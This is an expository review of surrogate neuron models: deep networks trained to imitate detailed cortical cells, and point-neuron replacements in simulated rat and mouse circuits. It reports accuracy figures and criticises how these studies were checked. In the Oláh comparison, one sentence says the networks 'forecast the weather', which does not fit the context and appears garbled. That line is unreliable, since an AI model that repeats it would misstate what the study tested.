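AI developers use a similar procedure, called distillation, to train a small model on a larger model's outputs. The detailed neuron model can generate as many examples as the modeller has time to compute. The modeller needs this slow simulation only to train and test the network.

The units of an artificial network are arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to it, and sends the result to the next layer. The number of layers needed to imitate a neuron therefore gives a rough idea of how complicated the neuron is.

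### How many layers a cortical cell needs

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, first tried the procedure on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. One artificial unit was enough to reproduce the neuron's behavior. The unit's weights decayed exponentially with the age of the input, at a rate that matched the neuron's membrane time constant, as the integrate-and-fire equation predicts.

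They then turned to a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large excitatory neuron whose dendrites reach from deep in the cortex towards its surface. They used a detailed model of such a cell from the rat's touch cortex, with a dozen ion channels in each dendritic compartment, and placed excitatory and inhibitory synapses all over its dendrites. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer failed to fit it. A *temporal convolutional network*, which applies the same weights at every moment to a stretch of recent input, fitted it well with seven layers of 128 units. On new input, this network accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variance in the cell's voltage below threshold.

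For spikes, the network scored 0.9911 on the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike gets a higher predicted probability than one without. Even with a score this high, false alarms matter because spikes are so rare. In the integrate-and-fire test, the area was 0.997 and the cell fired about twice a second. The group set the detection threshold so that 0.2 per cent of silent milliseconds produced a false alarm. With nearly a thousand silent milliseconds in each second, that allows about two false spikes a second, about as many as the real ones. Some of the false spikes were probably real spikes predicted a few milliseconds early or late.

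The network needed most of its depth to reproduce the effects of one kind of synaptic channel, the *NMDA receptor*. NMDA receptors pass much more current when the voltage of the surrounding membrane is already raised, so neighbouring inputs strengthen one another, and their effect lasts for tens of milliseconds. Beniaguev and colleagues removed them and left only AMPA receptors, which act faster and do not depend on voltage. A single layer of 128 units then fitted the cell as well as seven layers had before, explaining 95.0 per cent of the variance with an area under the curve of 0.9913. Without NMDA receptors, synapses on the topmost dendrites had almost no influence on the cell's spikes. This simpler cell was still more complicated than an integrate-and-fire neuron, because a single unit could not reproduce it.

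Seven layers is an upper limit, as the paper acknowledges, because the training might have missed a smaller network. The drop from seven layers to one is stronger evidence than the figure of seven, since the group searched for a good fit in both cases.

The group also tested a network on input unlike its training data. They trained a network of four units on random input to a single dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses, then activated the synapses one after another in various orders. The network's predicted peak voltages had a correlation of 0.99 with the detailed model's. A surrogate trained on random input can therefore predict responses to some orderly patterns, at least on one branch.

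### Feeding a surrogate its own past

The network that Beniaguev and colleagues built receives only synaptic input, so a mistake at one millisecond cannot affect its prediction for the next. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan, 2022) describes surrogates meant to exchange spikes in a circuit and produce a realistic voltage at every step. These networks take the last 64 milliseconds of synaptic input and the cell's voltage, and predict the voltage one millisecond ahead. In a circuit, a surrogate would have only its own past predictions of the voltage to work from, so the free-running test, which feeds those predictions back in, is closer to real use than the one-step test, which supplies the cell's true voltage.

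The group compared five designs on a cell with a single compartment:

- a linear network
- the same network with a simple nonlinearity
- a deep network with ten hidden layers
- a convolutional network based on the one from Beniaguev and colleagues
- a *CNN-LSTM*, which combines convolutional layers with units that carry a memory from step to step.

All five forecast the weather about equally well in a preliminary test. In a passive cell, which could not spike, four of them explained between 84 and 99 per cent of the variance in free-running tests. The simple nonlinear network did worst, although it had forecast the weather best.

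When the cell could spike, only the CNN-LSTM produced spikes. It explained 79 per cent of the variance, while the other four networks explained less than 5 per cent each because their output settled near the average voltage. Spikes take up so little of a recording that a nearly flat line can have a small average error. Size alone does not explain the failures, since the deep network had more adjustable weights than the CNN-LSTM (2.5 million against 2.0 million). The convolutional network's failure does not contradict the earlier success of that design, because Beniaguev and colleagues gave theirs a separate output for spikes and never fed its voltage output back in as input.

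Oláh and colleagues counted a predicted spike as correct if it matched a real one within a 10-millisecond window. *Precision* is the share of predicted spikes that were correct, and *recall* is the share of real spikes that the surrogate reproduced. The table gives the average free-running scores for the single-compartment cell and for detailed pyramidal cells from four depths of the cortex.

| Reference cell | Precision | Recall |
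|---|---|---|
| Single compartment | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| Layer 2/3 pyramidal | 86.6% | 90.7% |
| Layer 4 pyramidal | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Layer 5 pyramidal | 68.3% | 66.5% |
| Layer 6 pyramidal | 63.2% | 63.5% |

The layer 5 cell was the same detailed model that Beniaguev and colleagues had used, this time with 200 synaptic sites. In the one-step test, the surrogate's voltage had a correlation of 0.999 with the detailed model's. That test is easy because voltage changes little in a millisecond. With a membrane time constant of 10 milliseconds, a disturbance fades by only about a tenth in that time, so repeating the last voltage would also work well between spikes. In the free-running test, the surrogate missed a third of the spikes, and nearly a third of the spikes it produced were false.

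Anyone who checked only the average firing rate would miss most of these errors and think the surrogate nearly perfect. For every 100 spikes in the detailed layer 5 cell, the surrogate reproduces about 67 and adds about 31 false ones, so its total is only 2 or 3 per cent too low. This calculation is rough because the published scores are averages over trials that varied widely. The group's own test of single-compartment cells with NMDA receptors compared firing rates, which were 12.42 spikes a second in one model and 12.39 in the other.

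Errors did not build up in a 25-second free-running test of the single-compartment cell. The group credits its training schedule, which taught the network the resting voltage first, then activity below threshold, and spikes last. The test also helps to limit errors, because the network and the cell it imitates receive the same synaptic input throughout, and the effect of an old error soon fades in a leaky membrane. In a circuit, a false spike would change the input to other cells, and their spikes could carry the error back to the first cell after its original effect there had faded.

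### Changing the cell

A modeller can represent a drug or mutation that alters a potassium channel by changing a number in the detailed model, but the trained surrogate has no such number and needs retraining. Oláh and colleagues tested this with a simple cell, shifting the voltage at which its potassium channel opens by 10 millivolts in either direction. They kept most of the surrogate's layers fixed and retrained the last few for ten minutes on records from the altered cell.

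The retrained surrogates' voltages changed in the right direction but by too much. Above the resting voltage, one shift changed the detailed cell's voltage by 0.22 millivolts on average and the surrogate's by 0.40, and the opposite shift changed them by 0.20 and 0.35. The responses varied so much that some of the difference may be chance. The comparison covered only voltages below the spike threshold, so it does not show whether a retrained surrogate would fire at the right times.

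The 64-millisecond window is another limitation, because some of the channels that shape a cell's firing act over much longer periods. When a reviewer asked how the surrogate would respond to a steady injected current, the group added a final layer containing the Izhikevich equations. This layer has only five adjustable parameters and can produce several firing patterns, but the group tested it alone, supplying the synaptic current directly.

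A newer design keeps the known channel equations and trains a small network to supply only the missing current (Beck, Deistler and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*). In one test, the researchers deleted the potassium channel from a Hodgkin-Huxley model and trained the network on a single voltage recording. The network learned how far and how fast the missing channel opens at each voltage. The model's simulation then stayed accurate for twice the length of the training recording. It also worked with injected currents from 9 to 21 picoamperes, although it was trained only at 15.

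The learned channel was less accurate at voltages the cell had rarely reached in training. Training was also unreliable, succeeding in 17 of 20 attempts with clean data and in 8 of 20 with the noisiest data.

Beck and colleagues also reduced a cortical cell with many compartments to a single compartment, in which one learned current replaces the dendrites. This cut the computation by up to ten times, far less than a fully trained surrogate can save in a large simulation. The channels at the cell body can still be adjusted, but those in the dendrites are folded into the learned current, so simulating a drug that acts on them would again require retraining.

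### A circuit built from surrogates

The CNN-LSTM is fastest when many cells of the same type run together, because one network can simulate them all. Oláh and colleagues used it to simulate a tenth of a second of activity in 5,000 unconnected layer 5 cells, which took 12 seconds on a graphics processor. They estimated that the detailed models would take about a week on one ordinary processor.

They used this speed to study Rett syndrome, a developmental disorder caused by mutations in a single gene. It mostly affects girls, and its symptoms include intellectual disability and seizures. Mice without a working copy of the gene have fewer connections between layer 5 cells. About 10 per cent of the possible connections exist in healthy adult mice, compared with 7.8 per cent in young mutant mice and about 5 per cent in older ones.

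The simulated circuit contained 150 copies of the layer 5 surrogate. It had no inhibitory cells, and inhibition arrived only as random background input. After a tenth of a second, a brief jolt of excitation imitated a signal from the thalamus. The group ran 2,500 simulations, varying the connectivity and the strength of excitation. They measured instability by counting the spikes before the jolt, when a stable circuit should be fairly quiet.

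Fewer connections made the circuit more stable. On average, 322 spikes preceded the jolt at 10 per cent connectivity and 158 at 5.2 per cent. The share of stable circuits was 34 per cent with healthy connectivity, 54 per cent with the connectivity of young mutant mice and 64 per cent with that of older ones. The response to the jolt also weakened, from 135 spikes to 113. Oláh and colleagues concluded that losing these connections does not cause the seizures but does disrupt the cells' normal response. They also found that the strength of inhibition had a negligible effect on stability, but the circuit had no inhibitory cells, so it is a poor test of this.

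The journal eLife published the reviewers' comments alongside the paper. One reviewer, Andrew Davison, who co-wrote the commentary cited earlier for its speed figures, asked for an accuracy comparison between the surrogate version of the Rett circuit and a detailed version. Oláh and colleagues replied that the circuit was meant to show how well surrogates suit exploring many settings, and that an earlier publication had guided its construction. They gave run times of 21 seconds for the surrogate circuit and 54.7 hours for 150 detailed cells, which they had left unconnected because connections would have slowed the detailed simulation further. The reply contained no accuracy comparison, and eLife accepted the paper after further revisions on other points.

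The detailed model would have taken more than 15 years on one processor to check all 2,500 settings, even without connections. At that speed, five settings would have taken less than two weeks, though connections would have added to the time and more processors would have reduced it. Running the detailed model at a few settings on either side of the boundary between stable and unstable circuits would have been a useful check.

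The missing comparison does not affect the speed figures or the single-cell scores. It also barely weakens the finding that more or stronger excitatory connections make the circuit less stable, since the simple theory of feedback predicts the same result. The percentages are much less certain, because circuits near a critical point are especially sensitive to errors in how strongly cells respond, and nobody measured those errors here. Training used randomly timed input, whereas cells in an unstable circuit receive synchronised bursts.

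Two-thirds of the circuits with healthy connectivity were unstable before any stimulus arrived. A detailed version of the circuit could have shown whether its design or the surrogates caused the instability. Without that comparison, the conclusion about seizures is a hypothesis to test.

### More compartments, more cells and a range of responses

Later surrogates cover more of the cell, or more cells. *Multitask learning of a biophysically-detailed neuron model* (Verhellen, Beshkov and colleagues, 2024) predicted the voltage in every compartment of the same layer 5 cell. *NOBLE* (Ghafourpour, Duruisseaux and colleagues, 2025) trained one network to imitate 50 versions of a human interneuron, a cell that inhibits its neighbours. Modellers keep many versions of such a cell because different channel settings fit the recordings about equally well.

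*Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended NOBLE to 37 interneurons of three types, with a separate network for each type. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (Schofield, Ghafourpour and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to generate the whole range of responses the different versions give to the same input.

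| Surrogate | Reference | Score on new input | Tested in a circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhellen and colleagues | Rat layer 5 cell, 639 compartments | Voltage error 3.78 mV, against a spread of 13.20 mV | No |
| Ghafourpour and colleagues, NOBLE | 50 versions of one human interneuron | Error of 2.2% in voltage, 3% in spike count, 33% in width of first spike | No |
| Ghafourpour and colleagues, three cell types | 1,990 versions of 37 human interneurons | Error of 1.7 to 2.7% in voltage, 12 to 19% in spike count | No |
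| Schofield and colleagues | Many versions of each of two human interneurons | Distance of 0.33 spikes a second between firing-rate distributions, for one cell | No |

Verhellen and colleagues tested one-step prediction, giving the network the true voltages in every compartment over the previous 100 milliseconds. Its error was smaller than the roughly 5-millivolt variation between recordings of real cells. However, a separate output meant to signal spikes did not work. They suggest that a simple threshold on the predicted voltage might recover the spikes, but they did not test this. They describe their networks as poorly suited to circuits with feedback, and mainly propose using them to calculate the electrical signals that electrodes pick up outside cells when the input is fixed in advance.

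The human interneuron studies show that a network can have a small voltage error and still fail to reproduce the cell's spikes. NOBLE receives two numbers for each version of the cell: the current at which it starts to fire and how steeply its firing rate then rises. Without them, the trained network never fired, yet its voltage error was only 12 per cent. In the study of three cell types, a network without such descriptions also missed every firing response, with a voltage error of 8 per cent.

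The same study found that, even with full descriptions, the surrogate for one cell type did not fire in 9.3 per cent of the near-threshold cases in which the detailed cell fired. Its voltage error near threshold was 0.55 per cent, lower than at stronger currents, because a trace with few spikes is mostly smooth and easy to match.

A surrogate can also miss a feature that nobody checked. When a current pushes some cells below their resting voltage, the voltage drops and then partly recovers, an effect called *sag*. NOBLE's error in the size of the sag was initially 70 per cent. Further training on currents of this kind reduced the error to 19 per cent, and adding a penalty for errors in sag halved that.

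The surrogates did even worse on cells absent from training. When Ghafourpour and colleagues held back two complete cells of one type, the voltage error on these was 7.9 per cent, but the spike count was off by 53 per cent. They also compared the detailed models with recordings from real neurons, and found errors of 13 to 24 per cent in voltage and 35 to 50 per cent in spike count, considerably more than the surrogates' errors on familiar cells. On these measures, improving the detailed model may help more than improving the surrogate. For missed firing, however, the surrogates added more error than the detailed models already had.

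Near threshold, some versions of a cell fire and others stay silent under the same current. A network trained to predict a single voltage trace may produce a compromise that matches neither group. Suppose half the versions fire one spike, 100 millivolts high and a millisecond long, at times spread evenly over 25 milliseconds. At any instant in that window, 2 per cent of all the versions are spiking. The single trace with the smallest squared error is the average across all versions, a bump of 2 millivolts that no version produces. NOBLE's training uses the fourth power of the error, which would make the bump about 21 millivolts, still far short of a spike.

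Schofield and colleagues suggest that this kind of averaging is one reason NOBLE produced no spikes at a current where some versions fire. The explanation is tentative, because NOBLE also receives each version's threshold current, which should reduce the ambiguity. Their own method, *flow matching*, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a voltage trace, so different noise leads to different responses. It reproduced both the firing and the silent responses, as well as a split at high currents, where some versions keep firing and others nearly stop.

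Producing a range of responses takes more computing time. Flow matching was at most 42 times faster than the detailed models, whereas NOBLE was up to 4,200 times faster. The range reflects uncertainty about the cell's channel settings, not the variation in a real neuron's responses when it receives the same input twice.

NOBLE and flow matching take the complete input current and produce the whole voltage trace at once. In a circuit with feedback, a cell's later input depends on its earlier spikes, so the complete input does not exist in advance. A modeller would have to redesign either method to run step by step before using it in such a circuit. Schofield and colleagues leave interacting cells to future work.

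### From single-cell scores to circuits

A single-cell score can rule out a surrogate, since a surrogate that never fires is useless in a circuit that communicates by spikes. The score can also be enough to justify using a surrogate when the input is fixed in advance, for example when an experimenter wants to know how one cell responds to a set of currents. In that case the test is similar to the intended use, as long as the currents lie within the range of the training data.

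In a circuit, the effect of an error also depends on how the receiving cells respond to spikes. Suppose a cell fires only when five particular inputs arrive together. If a surrogate supplies each input and independently reproduces two-thirds of the spikes, all five arrive together on only about 13 per cent of the occasions when they should. A cell that responds to the total number of spikes over a longer period would hardly be affected, because false spikes make up for most of the missing ones.

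The errors may also be correlated between cells. The Rett circuit contained 150 copies of one trained network, so a fault in how that network responds to a burst would occur in every cell that received a similar burst. These shared errors would not average out across a large population, as independent errors tend to. Precision and recall for one cell do not measure whether its errors are shared.

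Feedback in a circuit can shrink or magnify a surrogate neuron's errors, so a modeller can't tell from the surrogate's score alone whether a circuit built from such surrogates will be faithful. To find out, the modeller has to run the same circuit once with detailed neurons and once with surrogates.

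## Replacing every neuron in a simulated circuit

In *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models*, Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues (2017) made the comparison missing from the Rett study, using a much larger circuit. They replaced all 31,346 neurons in a detailed model of a column of rat touch cortex with point neurons, then repeated the simulated experiments that had tested the original. Their procedure is automatic, so they can derive a new simplified circuit whenever the detailed one changes.

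They made the replacement in stages, which gave them four circuits to compare:

1. the detailed circuit
2. the same circuit with every synapse moved from the dendrites to the cell body
3. the second circuit with a filter added at each synapse, to imitate the missing stretch of dendrite
4. the third circuit with a point neuron in place of every detailed one.

If a behaviour disappears along the way, the stages reveal which change removed it.

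### A filter in place of the dendrite

If a modeller moves a distant synapse to the cell body, its current must be smaller and slower to have the same effect as before. To find out by how much, Rössert and colleagues activated one extra synapse on the dendrite in one simulation and at the cell body in another. They then subtracted the cell-body voltage in a third simulation, which had no extra synapse, from the cell-body voltage in each of the first two. The differences are the responses to the dendritic synapse, $V^D$, and to the synapse at the cell body, $V^S$.

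Suppose that a small extra current changes the voltage in proportion to its size. Then

$$V^D(t) = K_D(t) * i(t),\qquad V^S(t) = K_S(t) * i(t)$$

where $i$ is the synaptic current. The kernels $K_D$ and $K_S$ describe how the voltage at the cell body responds over time to a brief pulse of current at each location. The star stands for convolution, which adds up the lingering effects of all earlier current. The group wanted a filter $\kappa$ that would make a synapse at the cell body produce the dendritic response:

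$$K_S(t) * \big(\kappa(t) * i(t)\big) = V^D(t)$$

A Fourier transform rewrites each signal as a sum of oscillations with different frequencies $\omega$, and it turns convolution into ordinary multiplication. The condition becomes $K_S(\omega)\,\kappa(\omega)\,i(\omega) = V^D(\omega)$. Since $K_S(\omega)\,i(\omega)$ is just $V^S(\omega)$,

$$\kappa(\omega) = \frac{V^D(\omega)}{V^S(\omega)}$$

The kernels and the synaptic current have dropped out, so the two voltage responses are enough to calculate the filter. To keep the simulation manageable, the group approximated each filter by a single exponential,

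$$\kappa(t) \approx \frac{w}{\tau}\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

in which $w$ scales the total current and $\tau$ spreads it over time.

In one type of large layer 5 cell, $\tau$ was as long as 35 milliseconds for synapses on the far dendrites, and $w$ had to remove more than 90 per cent of the signal. A filter with that $\tau$ passes a 20 Hz fluctuation less than a quarter as strongly as a steady current, and $w$ then reduces both.

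The derivation assumes that responses are proportional to current, which is only approximately true in a dendrite with voltage-dependent channels. Rössert and colleagues therefore calculated the filters while each cell received the input it would get in an active circuit, so the filters partly capture how that input changes the dendrite, but only near those conditions. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot reproduce nonlinear computation within a dendrite, such as a local spike set off by neighbouring inputs.

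The group tested the filters on 100 excitatory and 100 inhibitory cells. With uncorrected synapses at the cell body, inhibition acted too directly and often silenced the large excitatory cells. Excitatory cells averaged less than 50 per cent agreement with the originals on a score that counts matching spikes beyond those expected by chance. The filters raised the score considerably. Three to five values of $\tau$ for each type of synapse worked nearly as well as a separate value for every synapse. But giving every synapse the average $\tau$ was worse than using no delay, probably because it slowed the synapses near the cell body too much.

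### Fitting 31,346 point neurons

The surrogate was a *generalized integrate-and-fire neuron*, which adds memory of past spikes and randomness to the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Each spike triggers an extra current and shifts the threshold, and both effects fade over time. The model also fires with a probability that depends on how close the voltage is to the threshold. Each cell had 14 parameters to fit.

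Rössert and colleagues fitted each cell separately, using its input current and voltage in the third circuit. They simulated activity like that of a living brain, with background drive at 93, 100 and 120 per cent of the smallest steady current that makes the cell fire. They used 180 seconds of each cell's activity for fitting and 60 seconds for testing.

About 20 per cent of the fits failed, affecting 6,412 cells. Either the cell had fired fewer than five spikes in the training data, or its surrogate predicted the voltage or spikes too poorly. The group gave each of these cells a surrogate drawn at random from the successful fits for cells of the same shape and firing type. But in the finished circuit, 18 cells fired more than 150 times a second, and some inhibitory cells fired far more than their originals. The paper attributes both problems to failed fits.

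### What the rat circuit kept

The group moved the circuit between irregular and synchronous firing by changing the concentration of calcium outside the cells. Higher calcium makes synapses release their transmitter more reliably, which strengthens connections throughout the circuit. The detailed circuit began to fire in synchronous bursts at about 1.3 millimolar. Moving the synapses to the cell body without correction raised this critical point to 1.35 millimolar and introduced fast oscillations. The filters removed the oscillations and brought the critical point back down. Replacing the neurons themselves then barely changed the transition from irregular to synchronous firing.

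The simplified circuit also preserved most single-cell responses. When the group simulated the deflection of a single whisker, the firing of individual cells over time correlated strongly between the detailed and simplified circuits. The delay before the first spike and its variation from trial to trial were similar. Cells that raised or lowered their firing in the detailed circuit generally did the same in the simplified one. Comparing each neuron with its replacement is a stricter test than comparing average rates.

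The simplified circuit reproduced quiet activity less accurately. At 93 per cent drive, it fired more than the detailed circuit, even though the training data had included that level. It also kept firing between synchronous bursts, when the detailed circuit was almost silent. Matching each cell at three levels of drive did not ensure that the whole circuit would match at all three.

### Further from the critical point

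Rössert and colleagues describe the simplified circuit as "slightly more sub-critical than the reference", meaning the detailed circuit at the same calcium level. In a sub-critical circuit, feedback is too weak to sustain synchronous bursts, so a disturbance dies away. Disturbances in the simplified circuit were weaker and spread less far than in the detailed one.

When the group stimulated fibres from the thalamus, the peak response in the 1,000 most central neurons was 25 per cent weaker in the simplified circuit than in the detailed one. At the edge, the detailed circuit responded more strongly as the number of stimulated fibres increased, whereas the simplified circuit's response hardly changed at calcium levels below 1.25 millimolar. The operating point was 1.25 millimolar, close to the transition. In the simple feedback model described earlier, if the feedback is 0.9, making it about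 4 per cent too weak reduces the response by a quarter. Nobody measured the equivalent number in this circuit, but errors of less than 25 per cent in its neurons could have produced the weaker response.

Correlations between groups of neurons were also weaker in the simplified circuit and faded over a shorter distance. They fell to 37 per cent of their initial value over 284 micrometres in the detailed circuit and 176 in the simplified one. At 300 micrometres, about 35 per cent of the initial correlation would therefore remain in the detailed circuit and 18 per cent in the simplified one.

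The group raised the calcium slightly to test whether the distance from the critical point was the only thing wrong with the simplified circuit. If it was, this change should have repaired everything at once, but the results were mixed. Precise spike sequences repeated by three neurons were too rare in the simplified circuit at first, but within 0.02 millimolar of the critical point they became more common than in the original. The correlations came close to their original reach only in that same narrow range. The group concluded that the simplified circuit has a real loss of correlation that its distance from the critical point cannot fully explain.

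The missing dendrites could be the cause, but the paper notes that the fitting method or the particular point neuron model could be too. The failed fits make this harder to settle, because overactive inhibitory cells would tend to weaken responses and limit their spread, which is the kind of error the group found. Repeating the experiment with better replacements for the 6,412 failed cells would show how much of the error those cells caused.

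The simplified circuit also saved much less computation than point-neuron models usually do. Simulators for point neurons often combine all of a cell's synapses into a few variables, but here the synapses kept many different time constants. In tests on single cells, the group cut the thousands of synaptic processes in each cell to at most 36 but lost some accuracy. They had not yet tried this in the whole circuit.

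### A mouse circuit fitted to experiments

Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues (2018) used a simpler surrogate and a different fitting target in *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico*. They modelled 45,000 neurons in layer 4 of the mouse's visual cortex, which receives signals from the eyes through the thalamus. The 10,000 neurons at the centre were detailed, with 91 to 264 compartments each. The 35,000 surrounding neurons, included to prevent artefacts at the centre's edge, were already integrate-and-fire neurons.

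The detailed neurons had passive dendrites, with voltage-dependent channels only at the cell body. The model's synapses also lacked the NMDA receptors that made the layer 5 cell so hard for Beniaguev and colleagues to imitate. The reference circuit was therefore already missing some of the features that are hardest to reproduce with a point neuron.

The group set the connection strengths in the detailed circuit using two half-second simulations, one with a grey screen and one with a grating of moving stripes. They adjusted the connections within the layer until average firing rates matched recordings from mice, while avoiding epileptic-like synchrony. Without changing the strengths further, they tested the circuit on other stimuli, including natural films.

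The group built two versions of the detailed circuit with the same wiring, but made every cell a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In one, each incoming spike changed the voltage instantly, and in the other the synaptic current lasted several milliseconds. The group first matched the effects of the thalamic and background inputs to those in the detailed circuit. They then fitted the connections within layer 4 to the recordings from mice, as they had for the detailed circuit. This last step did not require the simplified versions to reproduce the detailed circuit, so any difference from it could come from the simplification or from two different solutions to the same fitting problem.

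Average firing rates remained similar, as expected from the fitting target, but spontaneous activity was distributed differently across neurons. Three-quarters of the integrate-and-fire neurons fired no spontaneous spikes, compared with half or fewer of the detailed ones, so the rest must have fired more to produce a similar average. The integrate-and-fire circuit's responses to gratings and films were also concentrated in fewer moments than those in the detailed circuit or the recordings.

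The effect of rewiring survived simplification well, although nobody had fitted the circuits to reproduce it. Many neurons in visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. In the standard circuit, excitatory neurons that preferred similar angles were more likely to connect, and their connections were stronger. The group removed these two rules separately and together. In all three models, neurons stayed selective if connection strength followed its rule, even with randomly chosen partners, but lost most of their selectivity if it did not. The point neurons missed only the small difference that random partners made in the detailed circuit.

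### A better rhythm and a worse balance of inputs

The detailed circuit had a rhythm of about 20 Hz, which also appears in recordings from mice. The rhythm largely vanished in the integrate-and-fire circuit with instantaneous synapses, but a rhythm of 10 to 20 Hz returned in the one with slower synapses. This is good evidence that synaptic timing matters for the rhythm, since the two integrate-and-fire circuits had the same wiring and the same simple neuron model.

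Electrodes usually record neural rhythms through the *local field potential*, the slow voltage that currents produce in the surrounding tissue as they enter and leave different parts of many cells. Arkhipov and colleagues could calculate this potential for the detailed circuit but not for the point neurons, which have no separate parts, so they had to compare rhythms using the combined spikes of nearby cells.

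Slower synapses partly restored the rhythm but moved the balance of excitatory inputs further from both the detailed circuit and mice. Excitation in layer 4 comes partly from the thalamus and partly from other neurons in the layer. For gratings at a cell's preferred angle, the thalamus supplied 0.41 of the excitation to excitatory cells in the detailed circuit, close to the 0.36 measured in mice. Its share was 0.53 with instantaneous synapses and 0.68 with slower ones.

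The fit to average rates did not determine this balance. A neuron's firing depends on excitation and inhibition together, so a circuit with less of both from within the layer can fire at the same rate. But the two circuits would give different predictions for silencing the thalamus, which would immediately remove 41 per cent of a cell's excitation in the detailed circuit and 68 per cent in the point-neuron circuit with slower synapses.

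Some of the gap may come from differences in measurement method. In the detailed circuit, the group measured current at the cell body while holding the voltage there fixed, as experimenters do. In the point neurons, they averaged the synaptic input directly. The change in method cannot explain the difference between 0.53 and 0.68, because both figures come from the second method.

Simplifying the wiring may affect a circuit differently from simplifying the neurons. *A connectome manipulation framework for the systematic and reproducible study* (2025) describes a detailed model of rat cortex in which researchers kept the neurons but progressively simplified the connections among excitatory cells. The spontaneous activity of excitatory cells in layer 4 then depended more on input from within the circuit, whereas replacing the neurons in the mouse circuit made layer 4 depend more on input from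 outside. The two studies used different species and measured different things, but they suggest that if a modeller simplifies both neurons and wiring at once, opposite errors could partly cancel and go unnoticed.

### The larger visual cortex model

In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute extended the approach to all the layers of the mouse's visual cortex, in the 230,000-neuron model mentioned at the start. One version surrounds a detailed core with integrate-and-fire neurons, while the other consists entirely of generalized integrate-and-fire neurons. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, every neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position, inputs and outputs. Billeh reported in an abstract in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) that the group fitted the detailed and point neurons to the same recordings.

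*Brain Modeling ToolKit* (2020), which presents the software behind the model, reports that both versions had firing rates and direction selectivity (a neuron's preference for movement one way over the opposite way) similar to those recorded in mice. The earlier layer 4 circuit had almost no direction selectivity because its thalamic input was too simple. The similar results from both versions suggest that direction selectivity does not depend on detailed dendrites when the inputs and wiring are suitable.

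The detailed version needed a little over an hour on 384 processor cores to simulate one second, while the point-neuron version needed about three minutes on a single core. The detailed version therefore used more than 7,000 times as much processor time, even though most of its cells were already point neurons.

Similarity to recordings does not mean that the two versions work in the same way. The software paper describes a separate network of 12,500 neurons, which the researchers simulated with detailed cells, with point neurons, and as three interacting populations. All three versions produced a rhythm of about 20 Hz, but only after the researchers tuned each one to do so. Since even a model with three variables can be tuned to reproduce the rhythm, the rhythm alone is weak evidence that a simplified circuit has kept the original mechanism.

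Allen Institute researchers have since worked in the other direction. In *From point neurons to biophysically detailed networks*, Herrera, Liu and colleagues (2025) converted the point-neuron version of the visual cortex model into a detailed one, starting with point neurons because those networks are easier to fit. They first scaled the connections to match the point neurons' firing rates, then adjusted them to agree with recordings. The layer 4 results show that matching firing rates can leave the sources of a cell's excitation wrong, so those sources need to be checked separately in the converted circuit.

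### How the choice of point neuron can reverse a result

Modellers who use point neurons still have to choose among several equations. Tse, Ermentrout and Rubin (2026), in *Reconciling contradictory models of subthalamic nucleus contributions to basal ganglia beta oscillations*, found that this choice can change the sign of an effect. They studied the subthalamic nucleus, a group of excitatory neurons deep in the brain. In Parkinson's disease, this region and its neighbours develop an abnormal *beta rhythm* of 13 to 30 Hz, which effective deep brain stimulation suppresses. The nucleus was essential to the rhythm in one earlier model and weakened it in another, although the two models had similar circuits.

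Tse and colleagues simulated a circuit in which neurons outside the subthalamic nucleus generate the beta rhythm, and some of those neurons exchange signals with the nucleus. Adding the subthalamic cells weakened the rhythm when they were leaky integrate-and-fire neurons but strengthened it when they were quadratic or exponential integrate-and-fire neurons.

The explanation lies in how each neuron approaches its threshold. In simplified units, the leaky and quadratic equations are

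$$\frac{dv}{dt} = I - v - I_{inh},\qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = I + v^2 - I_{inh}$$

where $v$ is the voltage, $I$ is a steady input and $I_{inh}$ is inhibition that switches on and off. Both neurons fire at $v=1$ and then return to $v=-0.2$. The paper's examples use $I = 1.25$ and inhibition of 0.15 for the leaky neuron, and $I = 0.62$ and inhibition of 0.41 for the quadratic one. These values determine how fast the voltage rises at different points.

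| Neuron and voltage | Rate of rise without inhibition | Rate of rise with inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky, just after reset | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| Leaky, at threshold | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic, at $v = 0$ | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Quadratic, at threshold | 1.62 | 1.21 |

The leaky neuron's voltage rises more slowly as it nears threshold, so inhibition delays the neuron most just before it would fire. It tends to fire after the inhibition has stopped. The quadratic neuron's voltage rises most slowly near $v=0$ and then speeds up. It tends to get through the slow part while inhibition is off, and by the time inhibition returns, it is rising fast enough for the neuron to fire anyway.

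In the full circuit, the leaky subthalamic neurons fired about 143 degrees out of step with the inhibitory cells they excite (180 degrees would be exact opposition). Their excitation arrived when those cells were least active and filled in the troughs of the rhythm. The quadratic neurons were only 11 degrees out of step, so their excitation added to the peaks.

The result held over a range of conditions. Leaky neurons weakened the rhythm at every subthalamic firing rate tested. Quadratic and exponential neurons strengthened it most at intermediate rates and much less at high ones. Giving the cells slightly different inputs reduced both the weakening and the strengthening. Differences in the neurons' time constants are unlikely to explain the reversal. The exponential neuron had a time constant of 6 milliseconds, close to the leaky neuron's 5, but it behaved like the quadratic neuron, whose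 time constant was 20.

The study had no detailed reference circuit, so it could not establish which point neuron is right. Tse and colleagues suggest recording from both groups of cells during beta rhythms to see whether they fire in step, and note that the answer may differ between rodents and primates. Until then, a modeller who checks only the subthalamic firing rate could choose either equation, and the two lead to opposite conclusions about what the nucleus does in the disease.

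### Are point neurons enough?

The table collects the main results from the circuits that had a detailed version for comparison.

| Observable | Study | Detailed circuit | Point-neuron circuit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from irregular to synchronous firing | Rössert and colleagues | Near 1.3 mM calcium | Only a minor shift | Kept |
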